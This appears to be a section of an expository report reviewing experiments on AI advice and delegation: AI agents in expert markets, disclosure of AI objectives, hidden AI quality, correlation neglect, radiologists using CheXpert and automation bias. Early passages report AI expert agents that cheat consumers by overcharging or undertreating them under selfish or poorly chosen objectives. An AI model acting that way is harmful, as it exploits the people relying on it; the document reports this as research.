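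Human consumers were also wary of AI experts, and those who bought from them often ended up worse off. Liability restored consumers' willingness to buy, but they received only 38% of the income when the expert was an AI that had learned the game only from its instructions, compared with about two-thirds when the experts were human. They did better with an AI that had also received records of AI-only markets, because it charged much less.

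Another version of the AI learned how to look honest from 300 records of human play. Under verifiability, it charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Its profit was 2 either way, so it had nothing to gain from cheating. Human experts often set such prices. Consumers went to this AI as often as to human experts, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment.

#### When experts must disclose the AI's objective

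In the fourth kind of market, human experts decided whether to delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude, and a large majority did. Each expert decided under two arrangements. In one, the AI was always instructed to maximize the expert's income. In the other, experts who delegated could choose its objective, and a small majority chose one that took the consumer's income into account. The options included maximizing the combined income of expert and consumer, and pursuing only fairness between them.

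Giving experts this choice made little difference when consumers couldn't see what the experts had chosen. With no rules against cheating, efficiency was 52%, about the same as when every AI was selfish. When consumers could see the objective, efficiency rose to 74%. The share of consumers who went to an expert rose from 66% to 80%, and their average income rose from 1.7 to 2.9. The share who picked a selfish AI expert fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked an AI that maximized combined income rose from 20% to 58%. Erlei puts the efficiency gain from disclosure at roughly 20 percentage points, compared with about 35 from liability. Where experts were already liable, disclosure made no significant difference to efficiency.

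Disclosure worked by letting consumers choose a better expert, so it helped much less when every AI was selfish. In that case it drove some consumers out of the market, and efficiency hardly changed. Consumers did worst when the AI was selfish and its objective was hidden. They earned 1.2 on average, less than the 1.6 they could have kept by staying out of the market, while experts earned 1.9, more than in any other arrangement without rules. A shopping chatbot that earns a hidden commission would put its users in a similar position, even if it never flattered them or tried to persuade them.

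The disclosures in the experiment were always true, because Erlei's software reported the actual instructions. Outside the laboratory, a selfish expert could claim to run a considerate AI, so consumers would have little reason to believe anyone's claim. Erlei therefore argues that disclosure probably needs regulation to support it. Someone would have to check which instructions an AI received, and the expert could easily reword them after the inspection.

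The AI's objective also needs to be chosen carefully. In the AI-only markets, an AI told to maximize combined income treated consumers honestly when there were no rules, but overcharged them 92% of the time under liability. Overcharging moves money from consumer to expert without changing the total, so the instruction gave the AI no reason to avoid it.

#### When a newer AI acts for both sides

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the AI-only game with GPT-5.1. In one-round markets without rules, consumers again stayed out unless the experts' objective was to maximize combined income. Those experts attracted nearly every consumer by setting prices so low that they lost money. Liability again brought in every consumer. Under verifiability, all consumers bought from experts with no stated objective, even though the prices gave those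 experts a reason to undertreat, which they did.

Erlei and Meub also had the same players meet for 16 rounds, which could have taught consumers to avoid experts who cheated. With no rules, selfish experts soon cut their prices, and by the fourth round almost all consumers were buying, but the experts kept undertreating nearly everyone with a big problem. The AI consumers responded to the low prices but ignored what the gap between the two prices implied about the expert's incentives.

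Consumers who could recognize individual experts from one round to the next earned less when the experts were selfish, but more when the experts had no stated objective. The four consumers in a market could have earned about $102 between them by staying out for all 16 rounds. With selfish experts, they earned $160 if they could not tell the experts apart and $55 if they could. With experts that had no stated objective, recognition raised their income from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets in each condition, enough to show that the differences were unlikely to be chance but not enough to explain why the effect reversed.

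Rules that help people may also fail to help AI agents. Erlei and Meub compared their results with a 2011 laboratory study by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, measuring efficiency as a share of the possible gain over staying out. When human players could not recognize one another, a verifiability rule raised efficiency from 13% to 34%, but among AI agents with no stated objective it lowered efficiency from 47% to 9%. A regulator relying on the human results would have chosen the wrong rule for these agents.

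Both sides in these simulations ran on the same model, so the experts' advantage came from their information and their role. In a real market, one side's agent may also be more capable or have better instructions. Erlei and Meub describe negotiation research by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's personality traits shaped the instructions they gave their agents, which affected how the agents bargained. Outcomes also varied more when agents did the bargaining. Even if everyone has an agent, some people will therefore probably get better deals than others.

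#### When the adviser expects a second opinion

A client who distrusts an adviser can ask a chatbot for a second opinion. But the adviser can ask the same chatbot and learn what the client is likely to hear. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyze how an adviser would respond. The adviser they study wants the client's decision to match a target, which could be the truth or whatever suits the adviser's employer.

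Suppose a builder wants homeowners to spend $10,000 on a roof, and a popular chatbot recommends $6,000. Homeowners who ask only the builder follow his advice, and those who also ask the chatbot spend the average of the two figures. If everyone asks the chatbot, the builder can recommend $14,000, and the average will be the $10,000 he wanted. If only some people ask it, he has to recommend one figure to both groups, and in Liu and Sinchaisri's model he chooses the one that minimizes the average squared distance between what people spend and his target.

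| Homeowners who ask the chatbot | Builder recommends | Those who ask spend | Those who don't ask spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| Half | $10,800 | $8,400 | $10,800 |
| 90% | $12,769 | $9,385 | $12,769 |
| All | $14,000 | $10,000 | – |

The chatbot protects its users best when few people use it. As more people use it, the builder exaggerates more to sway them, and homeowners who rely only on him spend too much. If a sound roof really costs $10,000, though, the builder is correcting chatbot advice that would have led people to spend too little, and he misleads only the homeowners who don't ask the chatbot.

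These results depend on the strong assumptions that the builder can predict the chatbot's answer exactly and knows how many people consult it, and that homeowners never suspect he adjusts his advice. A homeowner who noticed that the builder's quotes were always far above the chatbot's would probably give them less weight. Liu and Sinchaisri did not test this on real advisers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

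### AI systems whose quality is hidden from their users

In the worked example, a private AI diagnosis helped consumers because it was always correct. Someone choosing among real AI systems faces the used-car buyer's problem, because good and bad systems can look alike. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) tested how people cope with this.

In the study, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether pictures of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could answer by themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They had to delegate before seeing the system's answer, so this was closer to hiring an expert than to reading a recommendation. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were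 bad, and participants did not know how many. After every decision, they learned whether the answer had been right and got a new set of ten systems.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones, so a low label always meant a bad system. Erlei and colleagues meant the bad systems with high labels to represent systems that do well on a test but fail elsewhere because of flaws in their training data. The experiment's settings let us calculate how often a delegated answer would be right.

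| Bad systems out of ten | Right answers when choosing at random | Right answers when choosing a system with a high label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time, so without labels, delegating made sense only when three systems were bad. Labels made delegating sensible when six were bad too, but when nine were bad, even a system with a high label was usually a poor choice.

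Participants who saw no labels learned little from their results. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. Across the groups with and without labels, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad and still delegated about a third when nine were.

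The labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three bad systems, participants who saw labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions than those who saw none, and with six they got about 0.8 more. With nine, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Participants still used the labels to avoid some bad systems, but most of the systems with high labels were bad too.

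Erlei and colleagues gave another group full information about each system's accuracy and the quality of its data. Nine of the ten systems were bad, but these participants could identify the good one every time. They answered about three more questions in every ten correctly than people without labels. Even so, they delegated only 58% of their decisions and earned roughly 18% less than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons for this under-reliance, but the experiment didn't test them.

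The bad systems were unrealistically bad. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15% of the time does much worse than a coin toss, and anyone who could see its answers would do well to choose the opposite. Most poor products fail less often, which makes them less harmful but harder to spot. Participants also couldn't return to a system that had served them well, because the systems were constantly replaced. In a smaller market, users could learn from experience which system to trust.

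Sellers in the experiment could not influence the labels, whereas real companies can choose which test results to publish. Suppose six systems are bad and more of them get a high label. If three do, delegating to a system with a high label is still slightly better than deciding alone, with 58% right answers against 55%. If four do, delegating gives only 53% right answers, so a person who trusts the label does worse than someone who ignores the AI.

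## Why an informative recommendation can still make a decision worse

A good AI system can make a person's decisions worse, even if they know exactly how accurate it is. They have to combine its recommendation with their own information, and the two may rest partly on the same evidence.

In standard economic theory, extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly. Suppose the loan officer is about to lend to the shop owner when he sees a new risk score. He can ignore the score and lend as planned. If he changes his mind only when the score gives him good enough reason to, his decisions will on average be at least as good as before.

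Using the score correctly means following Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. To do that, the officer needs to know how reliable the score is and how it relates to what he already knows. If the score is bad because of two late payments he has already noticed, it should change his estimate much less than if it reflects something he hasn't seen.

### What a recommendation adds and what misuse costs

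Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of AI assistance into a gain from the new information and a loss from using it wrongly:

*L*(*H*) − *L*(*H*, *A*) = *v*(*A* | *H*) − *M*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | The person's own information | What a doctor learns from examining a patient |
| *A* | The AI's recommendation | A probability of disease, based on a scan |
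| *L*(*H*) | Average loss when the person makes the best use of *H* alone | The doctor's errors without the AI |
| *L*(*H*, *A*) | Average loss when the person has both and combines them as people really do | The doctor's errors with the AI |
| *v*(*A* \| *H*) | How much *A* would reduce the average loss of someone who already has *H* and combines the two perfectly | What the scan result could add to the examination |
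| *M* | Average loss from combining *H* and *A* imperfectly | The cost of giving the scan result too much or too little weight |

"Loss" here means a penalty for being wrong, such as the squared error of an estimate. The left side of the equation is the benefit the person actually gets from the AI. Whenever *M* is larger than *v*(*A* | *H*), this benefit is negative and the AI makes decisions worse.

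Amin and colleagues prove the equation for a family of penalties that includes squared error and the log loss often used to score probability forecasts. With squared error, *M* is the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the estimate an ideal user would reach from the same information.

The value *v*(*A* | *H*) can be very different from the AI's value on its own. An AI that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist would be very useful to someone who can't read them, but might add almost nothing for the radiologist. Amin and colleagues show that the ratio of these two values can be zero or any positive number. A new version of an AI system can therefore score higher on tests without helping its users more, if it has improved only at detecting things they could already see.

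### Two weak signals that are strong together

A recommendation can also be far more useful combined with a person's judgment than alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't.

Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so someone she flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill (700 in 10,690). The same is true of someone the AI flags. But if the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, they both flag 490 of the ill people and only about 100 healthy ones, so someone flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

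If treatment makes sense only when the disease is more likely than not, neither flag is useful alone, but together they identify almost half of the people who need treatment.

Now suppose the AI examines the same scan as the doctor and flags exactly the same people. The second flag adds no information, so the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who thinks the two flags are independent will estimate that chance at 83.1% and treat all 10,690 people, of whom 9,990 are healthy. Without the AI, she would have treated nobody. Treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

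### How double counting turns a gain into a loss

A person usually already has some, but not all, of the evidence behind an AI's recommendation. Amin and colleagues call the share the person already has the overlap, written λ. They work out how large λ must be for a person who neglects the overlap to be better off without the AI.

Suppose the loan officer wants to predict the shop's profit next year, in units of $10,000. He starts with a rough estimate based on similar shops, and he also has 40 clues about this shop. The AI gives him the average of 10 clues, 8 of which are among his 40, so the overlap is 0.8.

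The model measures the quality of each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error. The starting estimate has a precision of 1 and each clue has a precision of 0.1. The combined precision is therefore 4 for the officer's 40 clues and 1 for the AI's 10.

Without the AI, the officer's total precision is 1 + 4 = 5, because the precisions of independent sources add. His expected squared error is 1/5 = 0.200.

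**With ideal use of the AI.** An ideal user would subtract the part of the AI's figure that he could have predicted from his own clues and use only the rest. In the model, the precision of this new part is

(1 − λ)² ÷ (1/1 − λ²/4) = 0.04 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.048,

where the 1 and the 4 under the fractions are the precisions of the AI and of the officer's clues. His total precision rises to 5.048, and his expected squared error falls to 0.198. The improvement is tiny because the AI has only two new clues and mixes them into an average with eight old ones. If it listed the two new clues separately, his total precision would be 5.2 and his error 0.192.

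**With correlation neglect.** The officer now treats the starting estimate, his clues and the AI's figure as three independent sources with a total precision of 6. He weights them by their precisions, at 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. If they really were independent, his expected squared error would be

(1/6)² × 1 + (4/6)² × 1/4 + (1/6)² × 1 = 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

But when the eight shared clues are misleading, they push his own estimate and the AI's figure in the same direction. The covariance of the two errors, which measures how far they move together, is λ/4 = 0.2. This adds

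2 × 4/6 × 1/6 × 0.2 ≈ 0.044,

which brings his expected squared error to 0.211. He gives the AI's figure a weight of about 17%, when an ideal user would give it about 5%. He is also overconfident, since he believes that his error is only 0.167.

In the equation, the AI's figure could have reduced the officer's loss by 0.002, but misusing it adds 0.013, so his loss rises by 0.011. In dollars, his typical error rises from about $4,470 to $4,590. Both the harm and the largest possible gain are small in this example.

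To find where the harm begins, let *p* be the precision of everything the officer has without the AI (5 in this case) and *a* the precision of the AI (1). The same calculation with symbols gives a person who neglects overlap an expected squared error of 1/(*p* + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(*p* + *a*)². The AI does harm if this is larger than the error without it:

1/(*p* + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(*p* + *a*)² > 1/*p*

Multiplying both sides by *p*(*p* + *a*)² gives

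*p*(*p* + *a*) + 2λ*ap* > (*p* + *a*)²

After expanding the brackets and canceling what appears on both sides, this becomes 2λ*ap* > *ap* + *a*². Dividing by 2*ap* leaves

λ > 1/2 + *a*/(2*p*)

With *p* = 5 and *a* = 1, the AI does harm once overlap exceeds 0.6.

| Overlap | Error without the AI | Error with ideal use | Error with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
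| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.222 |

### When the AI gets better

The formula also shows that a more precise AI needs more overlap to do harm. Amin and colleagues ask whether the person alone, the person with the AI, or the AI alone makes the best decisions as AI improves. The answer depends on whether overlap is low, intermediate or high. The line between low and intermediate is always 0.5, while the line between intermediate and high depends on how much the person knows and is 0.9 for the officer.

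| Overlap | Who does best as the AI's precision rises |
|---|---|
| Low (below 0.5) | The person with the AI, then the AI alone |
| Intermediate (0.5 to 0.9) | The person alone, then the person with the AI, then the AI alone |
| High (above 0.9) | The person alone, then the AI alone |

When overlap is low, most of the AI's evidence is new, so even a weak AI helps a person who double counts the rest. At an intermediate overlap of 0.8, the officer does best alone when the AI's precision is below 3, and with the AI's help when it is between 3 and about 4.4. Above that, the AI does better without him. When overlap is high, combining the two is never best, and the AI should replace the officer once its precision exceeds 4, the precision of his own clues.

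In this model, the only reason to take people out of the decision is that they make mistakes in using the AI. An ideal user would never need replacing, because he would always have some information to add. If users learned to allow for the overlap between their information and the AI's, assistance would remain the best option for longer.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But their model also includes evidence that the AI can't access, such as the queue the officer saw in the shop. Suppose the AI can access only 20 clues and the officer already knows 16 of them. The AI's precision can then never exceed 2, so it will never replace the officer or become good enough to help him if he double counts.

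The model assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the person knows exactly how precise each source is. It also assumes that people working alone make the best use of their own information. Real people don't, so an AI might help them in ways the model leaves out, such as catching arithmetic mistakes. Overlap stays the same as the AI improves only if the AI keeps drawing at random on the same pool of evidence, and a new type of sensor could change it. Amin and colleagues also don't measure overlap in any real occupation, so a hospital can't use the model to determine whether its own doctors are above or below the threshold.

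### What happened when radiologists saw an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that gives a probability for each of several conditions. Its developers had trained it on 224,316 X-rays, but it had no other information about the patients.

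In the experiment, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This history can matter a lot, because a cloudy patch on the lung probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, while cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

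Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once, but 68 read the same X-rays with and without the AI. Of these, 33 worked in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget earlier cases. The other 35 read every case without the AI and then again with it.

The radiologists used a slider to state the probability that each patient had each condition. Agarwal and colleagues compared these estimates with the judgment of five experienced chest specialists, counting a condition as present if the specialists' average probability exceeded 50%. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

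The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of them. With only the X-ray, the radiologists' stated probabilities were off by an average of 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding clinical history reduced this error by 4%. Adding the AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, a change that could easily be due to chance.

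When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own probabilities closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by about 18%. They also took 4% longer over each case, so they weren't using the AI to save effort.

The average combines gains on some X-rays with losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition less than a 20% chance, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and made those who were confident that a condition was absent less accurate. The second pattern is weaker evidence, because a person who gives an extreme answer on one reading tends to give a less extreme one on the next, with or without AI. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction doesn't change between readings.

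### Under-reliance and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues considered two explanations for these results. The radiologists might have relied too little on the AI, or ignored that its predictions came from the same X-ray they were looking at. The researchers call the second mistake signal dependence neglect, a more general form of correlation neglect.

Under-reliance alone would not explain the harm. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, though not far enough. If she changes her decision, an ideal user would have changed it too, so under-reliance reduces the benefit she gets from the AI without making her decisions worse.

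A radiologist can move in the wrong direction if she neglects the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own. Suppose a condition is present in 15% of patients, the AI gives this patient a 30% chance, and the radiologist has put it at 10% after looking at the X-ray. If the AI is reacting to a faint shadow that she has already considered and dismissed, she should stay at 10%. But if she treats the prediction as new evidence, Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to 21%, because the AI's 30% is twice the usual rate.

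To separate the two mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their probabilities:

log odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds without the AI)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal user has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to her own reading. A user who under-relies on the AI has a *b* smaller than *d*. A user who neglects dependence counts the AI's prediction as if she had never seen the X-ray.

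Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what each radiologist had noticed in an X-ray, so they used the probabilities she gave without the AI as a stand-in. To estimate how an ideal user would have combined those probabilities with the AI's, they trained a machine-learning program to predict the experts' verdict from both. They then checked which version of the model best matched the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI.

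A model with both mistakes fit best, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the shared X-ray fit much worse. For AI predictions between 20% and 60%, those versions also implied that seeing the prediction would lower the radiologists' average probability, but in the experiment the average rose.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This didn't fit another explanation they tested, that radiologists revised only upward, perhaps because they feared being sued for missing something.

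They then sorted the cases by comparing an ideal user's revision with that of a user who treats the AI as independent.

| Revision that treats the AI as independent | Share of cases | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than the ideal | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but further than the ideal | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

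The average effect was close to zero because the large gain in a quarter of the cases almost exactly offset the smaller losses in the rest.

Under-reliance can partly protect people from double counting. A radiologist who has a *b* of 0.26 and gives her own view full weight would go from 10% to about 12% in the earlier example, instead of 21%. In the shop profit example, an officer who double counted but gave the AI's figure only a quarter of the weight he thought it deserved would have an expected squared error of 0.198, almost the same as an ideal user's. Telling him to trust the AI more would make his predictions worse.

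Discounting every recommendation equally works well for the officer because the overlap is the same every time. With X-rays, the AI may have detected something the radiologist missed in one patient and merely repeated what she saw in the next. If she discounts every prediction equally, she loses much of the benefit for the first patient and still adjusts her assessment in the wrong direction for the second. Agarwal and colleagues found that in most cases either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone, which supports dividing cases between them.

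Both teams also suggest changing what AI systems learn. Amin and colleagues propose training them to predict what people miss, which would reduce overlap with what people already know. Such a system might do worse on a standard test than one trained for accuracy alone, but its users would have less information to double count.

### Which people gain

The AI improved the average accuracy of 48% of the radiologists. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data from the same experiment to find out which radiologists improved. By his measure, which used yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it.

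Radiologists tended to gain more from AI if they were less accurate on their own or better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more. That difference is as large as the average gain, but it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration. The data also can't show whether training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

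Which of the two mistakes is larger may depend on the kind of work. For *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment and on another with fact-checkers. The radiologists judged their own information about right but underrated the AI, while the fact-checkers mainly overrated their own information. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, and on statements where the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Telling people how accurate an AI is might help with the radiologists' mistake but do little about the fact-checkers'.

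### How far the radiology results apply

Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement with five experts, not whether patients had a condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. But if all five experts made the same mistake, a radiologist who got the case right would count as wrong.

Some of the results depend on how the correct answer is defined. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment as the standard, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and its predictions made them slightly worse on average. This test is harsh on the AI because it uses only readings made without AI, so any habit that unaided radiologists share counts as correct. When they used the five experts' average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict,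 the AI helped slightly. Uncertain predictions did harm under all of these standards, so that finding is firmer than the finding that the AI had no average effect.

CheXpert was an academic project from 2019. A newer system might give fewer uncertain predictions and so leave less room for harm. If it read only the X-ray, its information would still overlap heavily with the radiologist's. A system that also used the clinical history would add new evidence for a radiologist who hadn't seen that history. Moehring told Krass that the findings concern classifiers, not generative AI, for which researchers have no comparable standard of ideal use.

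The theory and the experiment also share the assumption that people use advice in a fixed way. The radiologists in the experiment had studied 50 example cases with the AI's predictions, but they didn't have months of experience working with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year.

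Radiologists may have agreed with the AI more often because they learned when it was right, or because they stopped questioning it. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the rollout, which left less time for disagreement. Patient mortality did not change, so any harm from the growing agreement was too small to affect it measurably. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologists and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably false alarms, but treatment may have cleared other clots before the second scan.

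## Why people accept wrong recommendations

Double counting can mislead people even when the AI's interpretation of the evidence is reasonable. But people also accept recommendations that are plainly wrong, including some they could have caught using their own information. Researchers call this automation bias, and they distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

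A loan officer who turns away a creditworthy shop because the software recommends refusal makes an error of commission. If he skims an application that the software didn't flag and misses a forged tax return, he makes an error of omission.

Errors of omission can eliminate the benefit of a useful system. Suppose 20 of a hospital's scans show a blood clot, and a radiologist working alone would find 17 of them. An AI correctly flags 16. If she reads the unflagged scans as carefully as before, she might find three of the other four clots, for a total of 19. If she only glances at them and finds none, her total is 16, one fewer than without the AI, even though every flag she followed was correct.

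Experimenters mostly study commission, because they can show people a wrong recommendation and count who follows it. Much less is known about omission.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Half saw ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

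Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered the scoring method in advance in *Trust or Verify?*. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or contradicted each one, their top diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had seen which advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

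| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, their reasoning scores differed by about 28 points on the cases with a planted error.

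Part of that gap probably arose because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, which raised its scores. A physician who ignored ChatGPT completely would have accepted none of its errors but might still have scored below that group. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

Without such a group, it is also impossible to tell whether using ChatGPT was harmful overall. Suppose correct advice adds 10 points to what a physician would score alone and wrong advice subtracts 18, which accounts for the 28-point gap. The AI then does harm on average only if more than 36% of its recommendations (10 in 28) are wrong. If correct advice adds only 2 points and wrong advice subtracts 26, the threshold falls to 7%. The trial cannot show which split is closer to the truth. It also cannot show how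 often ChatGPT errs in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate. Real errors may be harder to notice than planted ones if they occur mostly in cases that physicians also find difficult.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was trained on one collection of breast cancer images. The study used its actual estimates, which were very accurate for about half of the test images and substantially wrong for the rest.

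Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing wrong AI advice. In another 29, a specialist corrected a wrong first estimate after seeing correct advice. Earlier medical studies they cite found that wrong advice overturned correct judgments in 6 to 11% of cases.

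By this count the advice did slightly more harm than good, yet the specialists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both can be true because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, while a small mistake near the line changes the verdict. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A specialist who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

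*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

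| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all analyzed trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all analyzed trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

In these figures, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but the gap is probably exaggerated. Kahn and colleagues defined following the advice as changing one's answer to match it. They also seem to have included every easier trial with AI advice, since the number of trials they analyzed is about what that would produce. If so, someone who was right from the start and then saw correct advice would count as having rejected it, even though they had nothing to change.

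Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training helped the cadets. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. They still followed wrong advice less often than the public after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so neither fully explains the gap. The cadets also took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, so the gap may have several other causes. The results from Pakistan are another reason not to expect too much from training.

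### Anchoring and limited attention

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. To measure it, Rosbach and colleagues modeled each specialist's final estimate as a weighted sum of the estimate the specialist had made alone and the AI's estimate. The weights were 0.55 for the specialist's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

Suppose a specialist working alone would estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumor cells, and the AI's estimate is 40%. If the specialist gives the AI's estimate slightly less weight than their own, the final estimate is about 29%. If the true figure is 20%, the AI's error leads the laboratory to sequence a sample with too few tumor cells, even though the specialist did not fully accept the AI's estimate. The test may then miss a mutation that matters for the patient's treatment.

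Moving toward the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because someone who receives independent advice as good as their own judgment should give it about half the weight. But the specialists also moved toward the estimate when it was poor, although not as far, so they could only partly tell good advice from bad.

Attention matters because it takes time to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In half of the assessments, the specialists had a ten-second countdown. They gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgments in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. With so few cases, this difference in error is only suggestive. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for the pressure of a hospital, which comes from the number of cases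 still waiting.

Specialists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident in their estimates without it. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence also rose with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. These results do not show that confidence caused the reliance, because seeing an AI estimate similar to their own may have made specialists feel sure, but they do suggest that feeling certain is a poor reason to skip a check.

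### Reduced effort

Checking a recommendation takes work, and the more accurate a system is, the less often checking finds an error. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people check it less.

In a simplified example, a recruiter gains 1 point for a correct decision. Reading a résumé carefully always gives her the right answer, but the effort takes away 0.2 points. If her AI is right 75% of the time, careful reading earns her 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points and copying the AI earns 0.75 on average, so she reads. If the AI improves to 85%, copying earns 0.85, so she copies it and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

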